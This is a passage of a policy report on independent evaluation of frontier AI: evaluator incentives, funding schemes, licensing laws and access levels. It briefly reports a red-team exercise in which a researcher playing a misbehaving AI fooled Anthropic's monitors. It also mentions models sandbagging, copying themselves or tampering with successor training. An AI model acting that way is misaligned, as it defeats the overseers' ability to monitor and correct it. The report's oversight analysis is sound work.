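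2. The company prefers favourable reports. This is mostly true of public reports, especially ones that would delay a launch or alarm a regulator. It is less true of flaws that the company can fix cheaply, like those in ChatGPT Agent.
3. The company can act on this preference, because it decides whom to hire and whether to renew. That is how most contracts work at present, but a law or a long contract could change it.
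4. The evaluator has to make judgements that outsiders can't easily check. AI evaluation has plenty of these. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was either 6 hours or 13 depending on which successes it counted.
5. Nothing else costs the evaluator more than the lost contract would. This is the least certain premise. An evaluator has a reputation to protect, and a nonprofit that sells nothing but its credibility may care about that more than about any fee.

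If all five hold, evaluators have a reason to slant their reports in the company's favor. But the company can get lenient reports even if no evaluator slants one. Suppose ten honest evaluators differ in how much evidence they want before they call a model dangerous. The company can hire the one who wants the most. Codes of ethics for evaluators do very little about this, because nobody has behaved unethically.

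Some invented numbers show how large the incentive could be. An evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and has four years left on the arrangement. An adverse report would raise the chance of losing those four years by 30 percentage points, say from 10% to 40%. The expected cost of writing it is then

0.30 × 4 × $1 million = $1.2 million,

which is more than a full year's fee. (This ignores interest, and any costs the evaluator would save by doing less work.)

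Leniency is unprofitable only if the evaluator expects it to cost more than $1.2 million. If the chance of being found out is only 5%, exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $24 million, which is well above METR's entire revenue in 2024. If someone repeats enough of the tests to raise that chance to 50%, the threshold falls to $2.4 million. Checking an evaluator's work can therefore discourage leniency as much as changing who pays for the evaluation.

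The example also shows that the main problem is the developer's say over who evaluates it and for how long, rather than the payment itself. If the developer pays the same $1 million but has no such say, the 30 points and the expected loss both fall to zero. METR takes no fee from developers, but it could still lose its access and free tokens.

### Evidence from ratings, drug trials and pollution audits

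The usual warning comes from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank could go to another agency if the first did not give a security the top grade, AAA. Agencies gave AAA grades to many securities that contained risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's, one of the agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

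This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the fees were the cause. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide, and many people with no fees at stake made the same mistake. The collapse of Enron in 2001 is also limited evidence, because it is a single case. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud.

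Bak-Coleman cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. The review found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness. Some of that difference may arise without anyone falsifying data, because companies test their most promising products or choose weak treatments to compare them with.

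The best evidence is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire and pay a private auditor each year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half, picked at random, carried on as before. For the rest, they changed several things together:

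- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

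Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

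Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period. They reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules but kept underreporting at the others, which is hard to explain by some auditors being honest and others corrupt. Gujarat had already limited how long an auditor could stay with one plant. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a similar rotation rule for AI, which may help, but in Gujarat it wasn't enough to prevent underreporting.

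It is less clear how far this applies to AI. The researchers made all the changes together, so the separate effects of random assignment, the fee and the back-checks are unknown. The back-checks may be the hardest part to copy. A technician can return to a chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the reading with a legal limit, but an AI evaluator would need the same checkpoint, scaffold and settings, and there is often no agreed limit to compare the result with.

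Gujarat also had hundreds of plants that needed much the same measurement, so any competent auditor could visit any plant. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and an expert on viruses can't do the job of an expert on computer networks. The law required the plants to accept an auditor, while most AI developers can still decline.

AI evaluators may also differ from the auditors in Gujarat, where the market had driven fees so low that thorough measurement was hardly profitable. Many AI evaluators work for nonprofits and could earn more at the companies they test, so crude falsification seems unlikely. A more likely problem is a series of small judgement calls that all favour the developer. The experiment is strong evidence that the same people report differently when the company stops choosing and paying them. We can infer little from it about how large the effect would be in AI, though a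 gap as large as the one between 7% and 59% would be surprising.

### The options compared

Other industries have tried many ways of paying for evaluation, and Kalkar and colleagues collect several. The most useful comparison is between who pays the evaluator and who chooses it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors decide whom to fund; developers decide whom to admit | Donors have their own interests and can leave |
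| Public budget | Taxpayers | The government, often its own institute | Political support fades; the team stays too small |
| Company contract | The developer | The developer | The evaluator fears losing the client |
| Voluntary company fund | Several developers | The fund | Companies leave or never join |
| Compulsory levy | Companies, by law | Depends on the law | Companies lobby over the fees and what they buy |
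| Regulator-ordered review | The company | The regulator or the company | Often comes after something has gone wrong |
| Irrevocable trust | One company, in advance | People outside the company | The trust needs topping up |
| Joint public and industry money | Government and industry | Separate committees | Either sponsor can withdraw |
| Insurers or customers | The insurer or buyer | The insurer or buyer | They ignore harm they won't have to pay for |

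Philanthropy has achieved a lot with small sums. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Other grants were smaller, including $63,000 for a public dashboard for comparing evaluation results.

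METR's donors also got good value for their money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers four months in which staff published the Frontier Risk Report and a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher also worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would almost certainly have caught this if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR reported this harsh finding about a company that was hosting its researcher, which is some evidence that donor funding lets evaluators be blunt.

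But donations can't make a developer let evaluators in. Bak-Coleman also doubts that putting a charity between a donor with AI investments and an evaluator removes the donor's influence. This arrangement probably reduces that influence. A charity that funds many projects, and whose staff choose the grants, gives a donor less control than a direct payment would, though how much less depends on the charity.

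Public funding avoids commercial conflicts of interest, but Founders Pledge describes the US, UK and EU bodies as small teams that need outside expertise to do their basic jobs. It also reports that political support for Britain's institute has weakened. A future government could close the institute within months and lose years of work.

American public companies pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which uses it to supervise their auditors. The PCAOB shows that a compulsory fee can fund an independent watchdog, but companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts.

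Under a 1992 law, American pharmaceutical companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results. A company can't take its drug to a more lenient American regulator. But it still runs and pays for its own trials, and the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years. Payers can therefore influence the speed of a review even when they can't choose the reviewer.

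Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert. The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the expert. Having the regulator appoint the expert would suit AI well, especially after an incident. If the AI company made the appointment, the expert would still have much of the old incentive to please the company, although a regulator waiting for the report is harder to satisfy than the public.

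An irrevocable trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The trust started with $130 million for six years, or roughly $22 million a year. Meta can't take this money back, and separate trustees have to agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But Meta decides whether to add more, so as the money runs down, the board's position becomes more like that of an evaluator waiting for its funding to be renewed. A trust for AI evaluation would need either enough money to last indefinitely or a legal duty on companies to refill it.

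The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Since the two sponsors often want different answers, neither can easily accuse the institute of working for the other. This arrangement could work well for disputed scientific questions, such as how much a model helps an amateur with laboratory work, but it seems too slow for testing a model that comes out next month.

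Insurers want accurate inspections because they pay for the damage when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of a steam boiler that exploded in a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into today's TÜV inspection organisations. AI insurers could likewise charge less to developers with good evaluations, but this would only work if the law makes developers liable for the harm. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer can pay, and an insurer has little reason to care about losses above its limit. Similarly, business customers might pay to learn whether a model leaks their data, but probably not whether it helps strangers build weapons.

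### A pooled fund

A pooled fund collects money from many companies and pays evaluators through a separate administrator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary version, the AI Assessment Fund, to which companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare this with the fees that large American companies pay their auditors. The fund would grow automatically as companies invested more.

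In this proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the initial money for a fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. The fund could start without a new law. But a company that disliked the results could stop contributing, and one that never joined would save money while its competitors paid for testing.

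Kalkar and colleagues want a law that compels companies to pay in advance. A designation body, which could be part of a government agency or a separate institution, would decide which evaluators qualify. A fund administrator with its own governance would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. The fees would reflect the expected workload, including the complexity of a model and how often it changes, on a sliding scale. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

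1. Core verification pays for the ordinary evaluations, and is matched to the expertise and monitoring they need.
2. A protected reserve covers incidents, retesting and replication, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator can block its use.
3. Shared methods and new entrants receives open, time-limited grants for training, reusable tests and better access to information. Everyone can use the results on equal terms.
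4. Public reporting pays for compiling and publishing findings across many evaluations.
5. Administration and oversight covers security, financial audits, appeals and the work of assigning evaluators.

The third account addresses the problem Esposito and Zhang describe. If the fund paid only for finished evaluations, each evaluator would have a reason to keep its tests to itself or reuse old ones. A grant for shared tests funds work that benefits the whole field but that no single evaluator would find profitable.

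Evaluators would submit plans to a committee, which would reject any evaluator that lacked the necessary skills, staff or security before comparing costs. If several remained, the committee could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The chosen evaluator would be paid in stages, for example after collecting the data and again after delivering the evidence.

Evaluators' pay would not depend on their conclusions. They would get no bonus for a good result, and none for finding more failures, since that would reverse the bias. Kalkar and colleagues would also keep the findings from the administrator, so that it couldn't reward evaluators for results it liked. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers assigned auditors at random and later paid them for accuracy. An AI fund could pay for accuracy too, but only on questions where a second measurement can establish the right answer.

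### Objections to the fund

Cost is a weak objection to the fee, because at 0.05% of capital spending a company would pay 50 cents for every $1,000 it invests. If five companies paid an average of $30 million each (an invented figure), the fee would raise $150 million a year. That is many times what METR spent in 2024, but less than Anthropic alone expects to put into its work with Accenture in an average year. The fee could probably be several times higher without changing what companies build.

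Developers could lose more from delay than from the fee. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. A fund that invited bids for each model might still be comparing evaluators' plans when the model was released. It would be better to assign evaluators to a developer for a fixed term, perhaps two years, and let them test whatever it produced. They would get to know the company's staff, which carries risks, but the company could not dismiss the evaluators.

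A more worrying objection is that companies could capture the administrator. A few large developers would supply most of the money and have more staff than anyone else to argue about fees and rules. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and recusal rules for the committee, a publicly accountable body to approve the budget, and yearly audits of the accounts. Companies could give technical advice but not vote. These are sensible protections against interference in a single assignment, but they are weaker against slow pressure on the legislature to keep fees low or testing brief, as experience with drug-review deadlines suggests.

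The fund could also give one committee too much power over evaluators. An evaluator who no longer worries about offending OpenAI might start to worry about offending the fund's administrator, and if the committee's members all came from the same few organisations, their shared assumptions would affect the whole field. Donors and governments should therefore keep paying for some evaluations outside the fund, including ones the committee considers unnecessary.

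Evaluation costs could hurt both small developers and small evaluators. A fee that a large developer would hardly notice might burden a small one. A levy on capital spending mostly avoids this, but a fee based on workload could be heavy for a small company with an unusual model, even on a sliding scale. Exempting developers below a certain threshold would help. Small evaluators need expensive security before they can bid, and they must pay their staff before the first payment arrives. The grants for new entrants could cover some of the security costs, and an advance on each contract would cover the rest.

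The last common objection is that a fund would send evaluators without the right expertise. Brundage and colleagues describe a field with few specialised evaluators, who often concentrate on particular risks. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, might send a biosecurity team to test a model's hacking skills. Kalkar and colleagues would match evaluators to the task and allow a company to object if the evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a necessary qualification. This solves the mismatch but loses some of the protection that random assignment provides. If only two organisations can do a certain test, a developer will know roughly whom to expect and can try to stay on good terms with both.

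A lottery among the qualified evaluators would be a reasonable compromise, and it would work better as the grants brought more evaluators into the field. The company's right to object should have narrow limits, because each successful objection removes a name from the lottery. If there are only three names, a company that can remove two has effectively chosen its evaluator.

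## How evaluators are chosen, licensed and supervised

A lottery among qualified evaluators requires someone to decide who is qualified. At present, almost any organisation can call itself an independent evaluator of frontier AI, and a developer can hire whichever one it likes. Several American lawmakers want to change this by having a public authority license or designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems.

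### The IVO model

Kalkar and colleagues describe a designation body that would approve evaluators and keep checking them afterwards. It could be a government agency or a private nonprofit like ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees through expert peer review. To avoid conflicts of interest, the designation body would not evaluate AI systems itself.

Each designation would cover a defined kind of work, so an organisation designated to assess AI tutors for classrooms would need a separate designation to assess a model's hacking skills. If a job required more expertise than any one IVO had, several organisations could share it, with one of them responsible for the result.

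Applicants would have to prove their technical skill, their knowledge of the relevant field and the quality of their procedures. A small IVO could prove the quality of its procedures with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. Kalkar and colleagues also want individual evaluators to take proficiency tests, as forensic laboratory staff do. Ideally, the tests would be mixed in with ordinary work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. For AI, a tester might train a model to hide a particular ability and see whether the evaluator finds it.

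To protect their independence, IVOs would not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The designation body would inspect finished evaluations, choosing some at random, some because a lot depended on them, and some because of credible complaints. An IVO that drew conclusions its evidence didn't support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the body would stop giving it new work and review its designation.

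Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system for auditors. An accreditation programme would have several tiers and specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", working to government-approved standards, could revoke accreditation. Hardly any of these institutions exist yet, and the field has not agreed on criteria for certifying an evaluator.

### State laws

Illinois has the strictest law so far, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire an outside auditor every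 year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The company picks the auditor, who doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a company's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million.

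However, the auditor checks only whether the company published a safety framework on the required topics, followed it and made the required disclosures. A company could write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and pass. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the act excludes a consultancy that earns far more from the developer for other work than for the audit.

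California has two new laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a company to hire one. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after misrepresentations, conflicts of interest or security lapses. An IVO may charge the assessed company a market-rate fee. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish its findings about a particular system.

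This law gives companies little incentive to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An early version would have given companies civil immunity for harm from models that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Dropping the immunity was probably wise, since a lenient certifier would have been extremely valuable to developers.

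The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An ordinary capability test would probably not count. Auditors may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The audit report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

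MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as a first step towards requiring audits.

Connecticut is trying out IVOs on a small scale. Kalkar and colleagues report that HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that an IVO verifies can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Kalkar and colleagues mention no duty to publish the results. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

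### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to retain an IVO licensed by CAISI, according to the sponsors' summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The IVO would check whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate, and would report to CAISI. ArcaMax reports that the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, ten times the most that Congress set aside for its predecessor in 2024. CAISI's authorities would end three years after the law took effect.

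Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same framework. The bill had not passed as of October 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set requirements for two sizes of developer. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would choose its own auditor, who would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO.

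The IVO would judge at least every six months whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so managers couldn't change the final report before the government saw it. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could ask for a review of any redactions that seemed too broad.

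To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors. The Commerce Department would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or it seriously departed from its plan. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a good solution that the developer failed to carry out.

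This last rule gives an IVO a strong reason not to approve a model too easily. But the bill would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO that was only careless might lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

The company would still choose its own IVO. Licensing might exclude the most lenient evaluators, but the company could hire the most lenient of those left. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, like the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

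Both proposals could override state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the June draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk, which probably covers the Illinois requirement. The Act's own IVO requirement would start no earlier than a year after the government had licensed an IVO with room for a client. Very large developers might therefore have only compliance audits for a while.

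### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing and following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to evaluate their models themselves and to have qualified outsiders evaluate them too.

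The code lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the required assessment. The second is when the company searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means the shortage weakens the requirement.

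The company chooses the evaluator. It must explain its choice, or why it has no evaluator, in a report to the EU's AI Office, and provide any available reports from evaluators. It must publish a summary of its own report only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Act's duties for these providers began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, in which case the provider would not choose the evaluator.

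| Measure | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator? | What must the company publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The company | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an IVO | Nothing about the findings |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company | Nothing |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state approves up to five IVOs | No known duty |
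| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The company, among licensed IVOs | Safety reports; audits go to CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Yes, yearly | The company | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Yes, at least twice a year, plus the yearly audit | The company, among licensed IVOs | Summary and redacted reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The company | Sometimes a summary of its own report |

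### Who could do the work

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the choice of auditors considerably at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. Each of the main ways to organise evaluators has a similar problem.

Specialist nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well, but they compete for staff with companies that pay far more. They also have small budgets for protecting secrets from well-funded attackers. A few such groups could probably assess a few developers thoroughly, but they would struggle to do this for every developer twice a year.

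Large audit firms are used to handling clients' secrets and keeping records that an inspector can follow, and they can put many people on a job quickly. But they would have to hire or train AI specialists, and they often sell other services to the same clients, as Accenture does to Anthropic. AB 1405 makes it easier for them to enter the market, because licensed accountants can satisfy many of its rules by following their profession's standards.

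Government institutes can obtain security clearances for their staff and use secret intelligence, which matters most for evaluating weapons risks. However, clearances slow hiring and may exclude foreign specialists. Civil-service pay also makes it hard to recruit the best researchers, and the June draft would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more.

University groups can bring in people who understand medicine, education or labour markets, and they can often work without a developer's contract. But students leave after a few years, and academics advance more by developing new methods than by repeating a test on every new model. Few departments could protect an unreleased model well. University groups seem better suited to inventing and validating tests than to running them under a launch deadline.

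A shared facility could give all of these groups a secure site with computing power and common tools, so that each small team wouldn't have to build its own. FRAME, a project at Virginia State University, already provides shared infrastructure for studying how people use AI in real conditions. A facility for unreleased frontier models would be much harder to set up, because several competing developers would have to trust it and it would be an attractive target for thieves. Whoever ran it would also have a lot of control over other people's tests, as Singapore's institute did over Kenya's.

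Combining these groups may work better than choosing one. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An audit firm could check the company's governance while a nonprofit tested the model. But the audit firm would write the final report and would want to keep the company as a client, so the nonprofit should have the right to state publicly where it disagrees with the report.

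### Whether it is too early to license evaluators

One reason to wait is that evaluators don't yet have reliable methods for the judgements a licence would require. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose an evaluator thinks the chance of a model contributing to a $1 trillion disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $10 billion, so the verdict might depend on which end of the range the evaluator prefers. A government licence would make this guess look more reliable than it is.

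Licensing could also make weak methods harder to replace. Once the government had approved one IVO's plan, other applicants would be safest copying it, even if a better method came along. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Established evaluators would find it easier to get a licence than newcomers, who would have no record to show and less money for lawyers and security. AI companies may also influence the rules. California's working groups on the criteria for IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts.

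Official approval does not guarantee that evaluators will be strict. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the government had designated the credit rating agencies involved in the 2008 financial crisis. The designation may have made investors more willing to trust them.

But without licensing, developers largely decide for themselves who is good enough to evaluate them. A licence also gives the evaluator something to lose that the developer doesn't control. In the funding section's invented example, an evaluator expected to lose $1.2 million by writing an adverse report about one developer. Suppose this evaluator has three clients, each worth $1 million a year for four years, and would lose all $12 million if it lost its licence. Leniency would stop being profitable once the chance of losing the licence rose above 10%. Regular inspections might raise the chance that high, but without them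 it would be close to zero and the licence would make little difference.

It may be best for licensing rules to cover evaluators' conduct before their methods. A regulator can already check whether an evaluator owns shares in its client, sells it consulting, keeps proper records, protects secrets and admits what it couldn't test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar staged approach, in which IVOs would have to use validated methods only as these become available, and would say when no reliable method exists. AB 1405 mostly regulates conduct, while the FRONTIER Act would also have officials approve methods that nobody has shown to be adequate. Delaying licensing until the science matures would avoid that mistake, but it would leave the choice to developers for years.

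### Which risks and which contexts

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the leading developers, says outside assessment suits some contexts and not others. Other industry critics have objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Forum is right that outside assessment isn't always worth the cost. It adds a lot when the developer lacks the expertise or the public has little reason to believe the developer's own result, but much less when the test is routine and anyone can repeat it on a public model.

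Kalkar and colleagues agree that many uses of AI don't need an IVO. They would consider one for a model that screens job applicants, but not for the same model when it drafts emails. They also cite a survey whose respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. The disagreement is about who should decide when an IVO is suitable. A developer that expects a bad result has an obvious reason to call outside assessment unsuitable, which supports Kalkar and colleagues' view that public authorities should set the criteria.

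Kalkar and colleagues also complain that IVO laws focus too narrowly on catastrophic risk. In both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, this means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring system that wrongly rejected 200,000 applicants would not count. They fear that this focus will produce evaluators who can answer developers' questions about dangerous capabilities but can't help a school or hospital decide whether to use a particular product.

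This complaint applies better to Illinois and Congress than to California or Connecticut. California's SB 813 covers risks from AI systems and models without limiting them to catastrophes, and Connecticut's pilot lets the state set broader risk standards. It also makes sense to give catastrophes special attention, because society can learn from ordinary failures through complaints, lawsuits and existing regulators, but an engineered pandemic would do too much harm to learn about it that way. The FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate how businesses use AI, for example through civil-rights and consumer-protection law, but enforcing those rules would also require evaluators, with different expertise.

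## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Even a well-qualified evaluator can learn very little from three days with a model and no information about its training. If the developer then removes most of the evidence from the report, readers can't learn much either. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so developers and evaluators mostly settle these terms by contract. In autumn 2026 they agreed several new contracts and published more of the terms than before.

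### The parts of access

A developer can grant or refuse several kinds of access separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs. The outputs sometimes include the chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading it helps an evaluator tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming on purpose. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token is. White-box access lets the evaluator see the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, and train the model further.

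Deeper access helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 200 times has an 18% chance of seeing it, but one who can see the model's log-probabilities could read the 0.1% probability from a single query. This works less well for long answers, because the same dangerous content can take many forms. An evaluator with white-box access could also train the model to stop refusing, then measure what it can do.

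Evaluators also need access to models before the final checkpoint. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier. Companies often use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

Some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An evaluator needs documents, records and conversations with staff to find out whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. It can't learn these things by prompting the model. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission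 to do, and whether the models are aligned. They want these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Evaluators get anywhere from no testing time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can write tests for a particular model and fix the ones that don't work. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, so developers benefit too.

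### Access levels and assurance levels

In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels, which they match to three standards in the EU code.

| Level | Model access | Information | EU standard | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "State of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
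| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

An evaluator with AL1 access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. If the evaluator finds nothing, it can conclude only that its prompts didn't elicit the ability. AL2 access lets it aim tests at likely weak points, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. AL3 access probably allows the most accurate estimate of what a model could do in the worst case, though the evaluator might still miss something.

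These levels are useful for describing access, but they don't specify who decides which level a model needs. A developer that considers its new model a minor update could offer AL1, and an evaluator with AL1 access would find it hard to prove that the update was major.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of companies, which is a different matter. A team could have white-box access to a model and still not know whether the company protects the weights from thieves. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can give:

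- At level 1, the auditor has limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. It can conclude that the evidence it saw supports the company's claims.
- Levels 2 and 3 involve progressively deeper access and more checking, so the auditor can confirm more of the claims from evidence it gathered itself.
- At level 4, verification is continuous and robust to deception. Only here could an auditor say with much confidence that the company isn't hiding something serious.

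Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They place METR's 2025 review of Anthropic at level 1, so a review of this kind is not evidence that a company has hidden nothing.

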